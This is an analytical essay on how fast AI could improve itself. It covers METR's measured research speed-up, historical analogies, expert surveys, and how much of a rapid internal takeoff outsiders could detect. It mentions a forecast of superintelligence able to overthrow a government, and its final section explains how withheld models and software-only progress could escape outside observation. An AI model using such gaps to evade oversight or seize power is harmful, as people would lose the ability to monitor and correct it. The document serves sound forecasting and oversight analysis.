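METR estimates that AI already speeds up AI research by a factor of about 1.7, while people still choose the problems. If correct, this counts strongly against the expectation that AI would have little effect on the pace of research. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The estimate also counts against sceptics who think that even full automation would speed up progress only modestly, because it would be odd if removing the remaining human delays added nothing.

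The implications for the period after full automation are less clear. Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because two years' worth of progress on the index was enough to produce a very large increase in labour.

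Davidson has changed his mind less about the link from labour to total effort. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, so the most extreme bottleneck view, on which extra labour hardly helps, looks wrong. But he finds a moderate version more plausible, in which compute eventually limits progress to several times today's pace. Under that version, Anthropic should be seeing a doubling now. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, though far from inevitable.

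METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next twelve months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among the reasons to take the findings seriously. Davidson gives it only a little weight, since METR isn't confident of it and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Twelve months might also be too short for some bottlenecks to appear. If each new system takes at least several weeks to train and test, that minimum hardly matters at twice the old pace, but it could become the main constraint at twenty times. Similarly, a company might not reach Trammell's ceiling on useful parallel work until it tried to employ millions of AI researchers.

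Several commentators went much further than METR. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help, less than a year away. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lifland and colleagues forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They point out that the current acceleration is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*.

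The acceleration factor alone is not enough to test these forecasts, because it compares two average rates and does not show whether the later rate is still rising. A steady pace of 1.9 times the earlier rate gives the same total progress over a year as a pace that climbs evenly from 1.3 to 2.5 times. The steady pace could come from a one-time gain, such as the arrival of good coding agents, while the climbing pace would be better evidence of a feedback loop. METR found that AI's share of the acceleration grew during the year, which suggests that AI's contribution was rising. But if the total acceleration stayed level, AI was partly replacing some other cause that had faded.

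Even a definite rise would be consistent with a wide range of futures. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI sped up progress to 1.1 times the normal pace in October 2025 and 1.7 times in October 2026. If the excess over the normal pace grows by the same amount in the following year, the figure will be 2.3 by October 2027. If the excess grows by the same percentage, it will be 5.9. If the past year's gain came from tools that everybody at the company now uses fully, the figure may stay close to 1.7. Choosing between these paths requires a theory of the loop, and the theories differ over the same exponents as before.

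Both views of takeoff allowed for a factor near two at this stage. A factor of two is roughly the first of the doublings in research speed that Christiano described in 2021 for the whole field. The field has not quite reached that doubling, since METR's factor for all developers together is 1.4, with no estimate of how much of that is due to AI. A rise spread over a year fits Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's guess of a month between mediocre and great self-improvement. But research would also pass through twice its old speed in the smoother fast view, in which the dramatic part begins only after full automation, and in a gradual takeoff in which the pace levels off at five times the old rate because chips run short.

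## Cases in which a capability passed the human level

METR's assessment of Anthropic covers a period in which people still chose the research problems. No one has yet observed what happens after AI surpasses the best human researchers, so both sides of the takeoff debate rely on comparisons with other cases. Yudkowsky prefers human evolution, while Christiano prefers technologies that improved steadily, such as chess programs. AI's rapid progress in mathematics in 2026 is the most recent case and the most similar to AI research.

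### Four times the brain

Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same anatomy, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky (2013) used this contrast in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to argue that a modest change in a mind's design can greatly change its power. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, with much less impressive results.

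Yudkowsky also argued that improvements in thinking didn't get much harder for evolution to produce. If they had, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and only about 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. Yudkowsky recognised that these species are arbitrary markers, so he looked for further support in how natural selection works.

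The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, a mutation that made brains more efficient would have led to smaller brains doing the same work. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. Very small improvements also tend to disappear, because a mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population. At *s* = 1%, one such mutation in 50 spreads. At 0.01%, only one in 5,000 does, and it takes a hundred times as many generations. If each improvement to the brain had brought much less benefit than the last, the brain's evolution would have almost stopped.

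Human evolution is decent evidence against the idea that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more effort or hardware than the one before. It is harder to say how much of humanity's success comes from better brains. Yudkowsky grants that humans also outnumber chimpanzees and share knowledge through language. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. Language is a plausible example, because most of what a chimpanzee learns dies with it. AI developers can already copy what one system has learned into the next, so AI may not make a similar leap.

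Human evolution also lacked the kind of self-improvement that matters for takeoff. People invented farming and science without being able to enlarge or redesign their brains. Yudkowsky expects AI to go faster because it could do both. He may be right, but this difference means that human evolution can't show how strong the feedback loop from AI self-improvement will be.

Evolution is also a poor guide to how long takeoff would last. Alexander scales the 500 million years of animal evolution to AI's history since 1955, which makes the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans equal to about one year. He calls the comparison very forced, and it is, because nothing connects the two timescales.

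### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology. Simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could therefore go unused for millions of years, until they happened to help with survival. AI companies want useful systems from the start, so they should make easy improvements as they become available. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. Such a company's sales would jump once somebody noticed, but few companies make that mistake.

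In his published exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that evolution didn't select humans to build nuclear plants, yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people were general enough to do it. He concluded that some small design changes must improve ability in many fields at once, and that developers won't necessarily approach such a change gradually just because they want it.

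A commenter under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that such changes probably existed, since evolution found them, and that the dispute is therefore about whether people building AI would overlook them.

Researchers sometimes overlook useful ideas for a while. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports an AI researcher's view that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier than 2017, because its main ingredients were already known. That supports Yudkowsky a little. But the transformer first appeared as an improvement in machine translation, and its larger effects took years of scaling to emerge, which is closer to what Christiano would expect.

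Christiano's reply seems to remove most, but not all, of the evolution argument's force. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises the reply, but even its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Human intelligence is also a single case, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that it is subject to a selection effect, since there is nobody to notice the planets where intelligence never evolved.

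### Chess and Go

Games have much better records because players have ratings. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that the first complete chess program, in 1957, played at a rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner. By 1982 programs on small computers could beat most amateurs, according to Google Arts & Culture's *How AI is Shaping the Chess World*. Team Liquid dates the first tournament win by a computer over a grandmaster to 1988, when Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen. Its successor Deep Blue lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him in 1997. One match doesn't prove that the winner is stronger overall, so AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating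 of 2902, which no human had reached by 2020.

Progress in Go began later and ended more abruptly. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that programs were better than beginners by 1987 and superhuman in 2017.

| Milestone | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Human beginner level | By 1957 | Before 1987 |
| First win over a grandmaster or professional in an even contest | 1988 | 2015 |
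| Match win over the top-ranked player | 1997 | 2017 |
| Better than any human | 2006 | 2017 |
| **Beginner to superhuman** | **About 49 years** | **Over 30 years** |

Takeoff starts near the level of human experts, so the later milestones are a closer comparison than the total in the last row, which gradualists can quote. Chess programs took nine years to go from beating a grandmaster to beating the champion. DeepMind's AlphaGo took about 19 months to make the equivalent step in Go. Times for other tasks vary just as much. AI Impacts found that image classifiers took three years to go from the level of untrained people to that of trained people.

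People also disagree about whether AlphaGo was a jump from earlier progress, and the answer depends on which years go into the trend. Yudkowsky says that AlphaGo contained little new technology compared with earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go. However, in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was only slightly too early. Progress then slowed for a while, so a forecaster repeating the exercise in 2015 might well have given a later date.

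Chess programs kept improving at almost the same speed after they passed the human level. Between 1957 and 2006, the best program's rating rose by about 43 points a year. By July 2020 it had reached 3558, a rise of about 47 points a year since 2006. A program with that rating would be expected to score about 98% against the best human player in history. The early ratings are unreliable and machine ratings aren't strictly comparable with human ones, but the record shows no sign that progress stalled or sharply accelerated at the human level.

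Go programs improved faster than chess programs had. By October 2017, a new version of AlphaGo, trained only on games against itself, had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat the top-ranked player in May. That is a gain of about 363 Elo points in five months, which would have taken nearly eight years at the chess rate. Games between two versions of one program may exaggerate the difference in strength, but probably not by enough to account for so large a gap between the Go and chess rates.

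Both games therefore show that the best humans can be far below the ceiling, which is one requirement of the fast view. They provide almost no evidence about feedback. When Rybka overtook Kasparov at chess, it still could not write chess programs. AlphaGo is a partial exception because a stronger player produced stronger games to learn from, but people still designed the learning method. So the steady pace of improvement in chess after 2006 is poor evidence against an intelligence explosion, and AlphaGo's improvement over five months is poor evidence for one.

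### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Mathematics is closer to research than any game is. According to Patel, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the event Yudkowsky and Christiano had bet on. Early in 2026 it was solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps few people had tried those problems.

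Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems with checkable answers, rose much faster than forecasters expected. Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that the best score would reach 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September, according to Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). But a benchmark with a maximum of 100% can't measure how far AI has gone beyond people. Open problems are a better test of that, since no human has solved them.

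In September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (2026) puts the number of agents at about 10,000. If all of them ran throughout, they did about 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 working years. This is some evidence against a very low limit on useful parallel work, at least in mathematics.

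OpenAI's models produced hundreds of other results that autumn, many of them on questions that had occupied leading mathematicians and computer scientists for decades.

Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. *anaguma's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, relays the account of the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on the problem for a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster worried that OpenAI had trained on them. OpenAI denies seeing the work. If the model did benefit from it, the proof would be weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, but the evidence from the other results would not change.

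In a little over a year, AI went from matching the best school students in mathematics to solving a Millennium problem. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI must slow down near the top of the human range once it runs out of human examples. It is weaker evidence on whether takeoff will be fast or gradual, because AI went through many intermediate steps, as Christiano would expect, but did so quickly.

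Success in mathematics might also be weak evidence about other fields. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argued that AI becomes superhuman with relatively little research effort wherever a program can easily check the answers, as in board games. Anyone who accepted that argument already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics early, so they have less reason to revise their expectations about other fields when it does.

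### Patel's case for AI research

Ord found "very little evidence" that current AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. Patel thinks AI research will go the same way, and now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

AI research may need the ability even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, and often value a conjecture mainly for the theory it inspires, whereas AI companies want a method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. They would benefit greatly from a system that kept trying combinations of known ideas. Patel cites the transformer as an example of how valuable such a combination can be.

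This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that AI must first become a great theorist. But mathematics has another advantage besides not always needing new theory. A proof checker can settle whether a proof is correct in a short time and without a large experiment. Some parts of AI research come close to this, and others are very different. The entries here are rough judgements:

| Work in AI research | Can a program check the result? | How long does the check take? |
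|---|---|---|
| Making existing code run faster | Yes, if the output stays the same | Seconds or minutes |
| Training a small model more efficiently | Yes, from its errors on unseen text | Minutes to days |
| Finding methods that help the largest models | Yes, but small tests can mislead | Weeks or months at full size |
| Making a model better at open-ended work | Partly, since scores can rise without better work | Months of real use |
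| Choosing which questions to pursue | Hardly at all | Often years |

AI's most impressive research results so far come mainly from the top two rows. Mathematics has its own version of the bottom row. Patel's June interview with Grant Sanderson, creator of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, covered how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough.

The middle row shows why thousands of agents may help less in AI research than they did with Navier–Stokes. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for experiments, and a convincing test of a new method uses 10,000 of them for a month. The company can test ten methods a month, whether it has a thousand AI researchers or a million. A million might choose better methods to test, but they can't check ideas with as little computing as agents working on a proof can.

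### Who defines the score?

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that somebody has to define a measure before AI can improve on it, and that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures a system can't game. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research already has good measures. The main one is how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of its training data. Others could be how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

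Reed doubts that measures like these are enough. He argues that AI researchers shut in a data centre couldn't tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. A test of political skill, for example, wouldn't show whether a new model had become better at winning elections.

Patel's best evidence is that general methods have spread well beyond the tasks that produced them. The transformer was developed for translation and now generates images. Developers refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models became useful in many other fields. But the spread is uneven. Patel says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but admits that it still can't take over editing Patel's videos. METR also found much shorter time horizons for operating a computer by sight. Reed is probably too pessimistic about general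 methods, but Patel may be too optimistic about how soon they will extend to skills that nobody can score.

AI research also differs from all the comparison cases because a better way of training AI can produce a better AI researcher. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, doesn't make the system that found it any better at mathematics unless somebody uses the proof in training. This favours the fast view, because an AI that passed the best humans at AI research could speed up in a way that chess programs never did.

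But the quick checks at the top of the table speed up only the search for improvements. The generation time still depends mostly on how long a company takes to train and test a new model. How much that time can shrink matters more for takeoff than how many theorems AI proves.

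## What experts expect, and why the same facts leave them divided

The mathematical results that changed Patel's mind and METR's main findings about Anthropic were public, but other well-informed people who know about both still expect something much slower. AI researchers were already split in 2023, when AI Impacts asked them about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. Of the 299 who answered, 9% thought the argument was quite likely (over 80%) to be broadly correct, and another 20% thought it likely.

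### Agreement up to the automated researcher

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 had published on the subject, eight came through conference workshops, and ten came through personal contacts or other interviewees. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, and nine were academics. People with strong views may have been more likely to accept, so the counts are weak evidence of what the whole profession thinks, and the reasons interviewees gave are more useful.

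Seventeen experts described much the same path. AI first speeds up researchers, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research alone. Their predictions diverged after that point. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself, yet 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. These answers are compatible because the definition they heard gave no timescale. Someone who expects the process to take ten weeks and someone who expects ten years could both accept that definition.

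Eleven interviewees mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that a few exceptional ideas matter far more than the rest, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. However, one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change that people could observe.

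The two groups also work in very different environments. Company staff said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement, and one recalled seeing earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong. Academics said their field rewards scepticism, and that anyone who raises the subject may look like a crackpot. Some interviewees pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that the companies also need to impress investors. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argues that the competitive culture of AI in San Francisco amplifies any concern about AI. Company staff may therefore be both better informed and more biased, and the interviews can't separate the two effects.

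When Field and colleagues asked interviewees what would change their minds, many named achievements in coding. One wanted 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, and another was watching for a 40-hour time horizon. A PhD student wanted AI to invent a new approach to post-training and show that it worked on a model with 30 billion parameters. These achievements would be good signs that automated research is getting close, but little evidence of how fast progress would be afterwards.

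### The odds of a threefold acceleration

A pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly about the speed of progress. Its participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, called experts here, and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records in general forecasting contests.

The question used effective compute, which combines the gains from larger training runs and better algorithms into one number. If a new model is trained with twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace.

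The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When told to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the groups gave medians of 20.5% and 18%. METR concluded that this one observation would resolve most of the disagreement, but nearly all the change was in the superforecasters' median. If we treat each median as one person's opinion, the observation has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for the superforecaster and 1.03 for the expert.

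The experts gave more weight to another hypothetical, in which a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, they thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts apparently saw a large gap between finishing a month-long project and doing a researcher's whole job. Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people at day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

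A threefold acceleration is also a low bar for a takeoff. Together, the 90% speed-up of 2024 and METR's later factor of 1.4 for all developers already bring progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index to about 2.7 times its pre-2024 rate. The index is only a rough substitute for effective compute, and the question requires the pace to last two years. Still, the rate of AI progress could plausibly triple while people continue to direct the research, with much of the increase coming from reasoning models rather than feedback.

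The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid and a halving or doubling of world energy use in one year. The experts' median estimates were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do almost any mental work, and expected energy use to change massively as a result. Superforecasters were split on whether AI would be that capable, and doubted that energy use would change so much because they expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit it.

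METR treats the results as only suggestive because there were 18 participants, and some seem to have understood the question differently. But the participants' reasons show a disagreement that evidence about AI research can't settle. Two people could agree completely on how fast AI will improve and still disagree about takeoff, which Christiano measures by world output.

### Three forecasts from November 2026

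On 27 November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project debated whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, puts Erdil's probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. Erdil's own figure was 10–20% over the next three years.

Erdil said he and Kokotajlo differed mainly over how likely it was that the software feedback loop could fit something like ten years of progress into six months without more chips or real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that it could. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to automate AI research completely in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects that acceleration to quickly remove AI's present weaknesses, including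 its need for so much data.

The experts disagree less than it sounds. An observation four times as likely with an intelligence explosion as without one would raise someone's estimated probability of an explosion from 20% to 50%.

Erdil gives a 20% chance of an explosion by the end of 2028, but a median date of 2040 for full automation. If we treat the two milestones as one, that is nearly 10% a year for the next two years and then less than 3% a year until 2040. These odds make sense if the software loop either works soon or doesn't work, in which case automation has to wait for slower progress in chips, data and robots. Erdil's timeline has also shortened a lot since an interview Patel published in April 2025, in which Erdil expected AI that could match people generally to take about three more decades.

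Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he thought AI might match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. He expects the following year to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. A takeoff lasting a year or more is still slower than the fast view predicts, so his forecast is startling mostly because of how soon the takeoff might begin.

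Patel relies on checkable measures of progress and also has an answer to the data shortage that worries Erdil. Patel says public training data has improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. If AI can do this work too, the supply of useful data isn't fixed.

The entries in the last column are inferences from what each forecaster assumes.

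| Forecaster | Main assumption | What should count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Software improvement soon fades without more chips and real-world data. | AI keeps speeding up its own progress for many months while chips and outside data stay nearly fixed. |
| Kokotajlo | AI research is close to full automation, which will then speed up progress a lot. | Companies still need their researchers in 2029, or stop needing them and progress hardly speeds up. |
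| Patel | Checkable measures capture most of what makes AI generally capable. | AI researchers keep raising the scores, but the resulting models still can't learn ordinary jobs. |

Some of the predictions for 2027 won't do much to settle the disagreement. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, by then. That would please Patel, who counts quick mastery of a new game as a sign of general intelligence, but it wouldn't surprise Erdil.

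People who expect a gradual AI takeoff can still expect it soon. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, the leading gradualist, now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows development.

### One report, several reactions

METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised the AI Futures Project. In August the project's most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched the new figure gave a median date of February 2027. Extrapolating from the productivity gains reported by staff gave mid-2028.

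The February date deserves less trust than the mid-2028 one. It comes from a small, unusual subset of the model's runs, recent evidence had counted against the model, and Lifland and colleagues themselves look for ways in which it was wrong. The estimate also moves later if the runs must match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. In their previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already noted that people strongly disagree about how much the growth of time horizons will accelerate, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions.

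Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Mowshowitz asks what people had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace. People who had believed the companies would have been less surprised by METR's report, so they had less reason to change their forecasts.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the course of the Cold War, which made it unclear what "expert" meant.

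People can disagree about the same evidence without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose one person gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. Both then read a report that is twice as probable if takeoff will be fast as if it won't be. The first should move to 18% and the second to 67%, which leaves them further apart in percentage points even though both updated correctly. After ten independent reports of the same strength, both would be above 99%. Persistent disagreement therefore suggests that the evidence so far is weak compared with the differences people started with. It doesn't show that the question is unanswerable or that the right answer is between the opposing views.

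Experts also don't all see the same evidence. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's reasoning, and researchers inside each company see systems that nobody else does. Some of the disagreement might disappear if the companies published more, but much of the uncertainty would remain. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a large study, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

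### What a good record is a record of

One way to try to settle the disagreement is to trust whoever has been right so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a forecast that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have been fairly accurate.

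Some forecasts were far off. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium problems in about 2054. Murphy and colleagues' experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. It happened in September 2026. Todd had given it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Most forecasters also expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

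This is a good reason to distrust the slowest forecasts of when AI will automate research, but a much weaker reason to prefer one view of takeoff, partly because the scored questions weren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and his own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Someone who expected the new trend to continue would have done well on mathematics, coding and time horizons, so getting all three right is closer to one correct prediction than to three.

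The forecasts also covered only part of what an explosion requires:

P(explosion by 2029) = P(AI research automated in time) × P(large acceleration, given automation)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic gives the first of these, automation, a 50% chance and the second a 30% chance, for a combined 15%. A believer gives them 85% and 65%, for a combined 55%. If the believer has the better record of predicting AI progress, the sceptic might reasonably adopt the believer's 85% for automation, which raises the sceptic's combined figure to about 26%. Most of the gap remains because they still disagree about the second factor, on which neither has a record.

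Forecasters' track records also vary by subject. Most were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment, including many who expected its abilities to improve much more slowly than they did. Lambert recalls that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive when predicted. A forecaster can therefore underestimate how soon AI will do well on tests and still expect its effects on the world too early.

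The scenario *AI 2027* has one of the best records. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the pace, this takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before adjusting for slower growth in chips and staff. It is fair to infer the later start from this record, but not the longer takeoff, because the 65% comes from a year in which people did most of the research, while the length of the takeoff depends on how strongly AI feeds back into its own development. The same grade for 2025 would have been compatible with a takeoff of three months or five years.

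## Whether a rapid takeoff would be visible from outside

Most forecasters rely on public evidence, but the evidence that could settle their disagreement would first appear inside an AI company. The AI that takes over research would be in internal deployment, meaning that the company uses it in its own work before releasing it, if it ever does. Everyone else would know only what the company published, what leaked, and what customers or satellites could detect.

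If outsiders could easily miss a takeoff, seeing no signs of one is only weak evidence that none has begun. Suppose, using invented numbers, that outsiders have a 60% chance of noticing a rapid takeoff within three months of its start. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that one has just begun, and then sees nothing unusual for three months, should still think there is about a 4% chance that it did.

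### Thirty months of progress in one release

Suppose progress inside a company becomes ten times as fast, and the company releases a new model every three months. Each release would then contain 30 months of progress at the old pace. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by about 13 points a year in 2025, or about 3 points a quarter. At ten times that rate, the score would rise by over 32 points a quarter, more than the gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

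The public would see a jump between releases even if the company's staff got a slightly better system every week. On Christiano's gradual view, every system has a slightly weaker predecessor already in use, but during a rapid takeoff that predecessor might be in use only inside the company. A jump between public models is therefore poor evidence that progress itself was discontinuous.

A takeoff lasting less than six months would contain at most two of these quarterly releases. Outsiders could compare them with older models and tell that progress had become faster, but they would struggle to tell whether it was still speeding up. A two-month takeoff would have a one-in-three chance of containing no release.

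Companies also delay releasing models, often to test them. The table shows how much progress a company would make during the delay, measured at the old pace.

| Delay before release | At 2 times the old pace | At 10 times | At 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 10 months | 4.2 years |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years |

A six-month delay between building a model and releasing it is realistic, since Field and colleagues note that OpenAI spent six months on safety research and other preparations before releasing GPT-4. At METR's estimate of the current pace at Anthropic, this delay would put the public behind by about as much progress as used to take a year, which is uncomfortable but manageable. At ten times the old pace, the public would be judging takeoff by systems that were behind by what used to be five years of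 progress.

### What outsiders could observe

Benchmark scores of public models are the easiest signal to follow, but companies choose which models to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic didn't plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. A company can also release a cheaper model trained to imitate its best one, as one of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected. Public scores would then measure the cheaper models.

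Outside observers may also see a sudden acceleration when nothing inside a company has changed, for example if it releases a model after holding it back for nine months. To correct for this, they need to know when each model became available to the company's own staff. METR had these dates for Anthropic, and Brinsa considers them among the most useful information in METR's assessment.

Published discoveries can reveal a model that nobody outside the company has used. If a company solved hard problems in many fields at once, and no public model could do anything similar, a much stronger internal model would be the obvious explanation. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 were a signal of this kind. But the discoveries that matter most for takeoff are better ways of building AI, and companies have the most reason to keep these secret. A company could regularly publish proofs without disclosing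 that its training methods had become a hundred times more efficient.

Large data centres are almost impossible to hide, because satellites can photograph the buildings and power companies know how much electricity they use. New construction would therefore be a good early sign of a takeoff that depended on more chips. A software feedback loop would be harder to detect, because by definition it runs on existing chips, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or running AI systems that do research.

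When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August 2026, other work took over most of their chips, so an outsider tracking electricity use would have noticed almost nothing. An outsider could in principle check whether a company has more chips than it needs to serve its customers, but that requires knowing how many requests the company handles and how much computing each takes, and outsiders generally have only rough estimates of both.

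Outsiders would probably see a gradual takeoff driven by new chips years in advance, but a fast one on existing chips might cause no physical change they could photograph. A lack of construction activity is therefore much better evidence against the first than against the second.

Hiring is a weak signal because it could move in either direction. A company whose AI did all the research might stop recruiting researchers, or it might recruit more people to check the AI's work. Layoffs have many ordinary explanations, and a company that wanted to avoid suspicion could move its researchers to other teams. Fast hiring doesn't rule out an AI-driven speed-up, since Anthropic's researchers were unsure how much of their own speed-up came from new staff.

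Revenue shows how much customers value the AI that a company sells. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

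Two companies' combined revenue can grow faster each year even if neither company's growth rate rises. Suppose one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

Revenue might stop growing during a takeoff. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. A company that believed this would move chips from its customers to its own research, and its sales could stall while its research accelerated. Higher prices and tighter limits on use would then be signs of a takeoff, but a popular product and a shortage of chips would likely cause them too.

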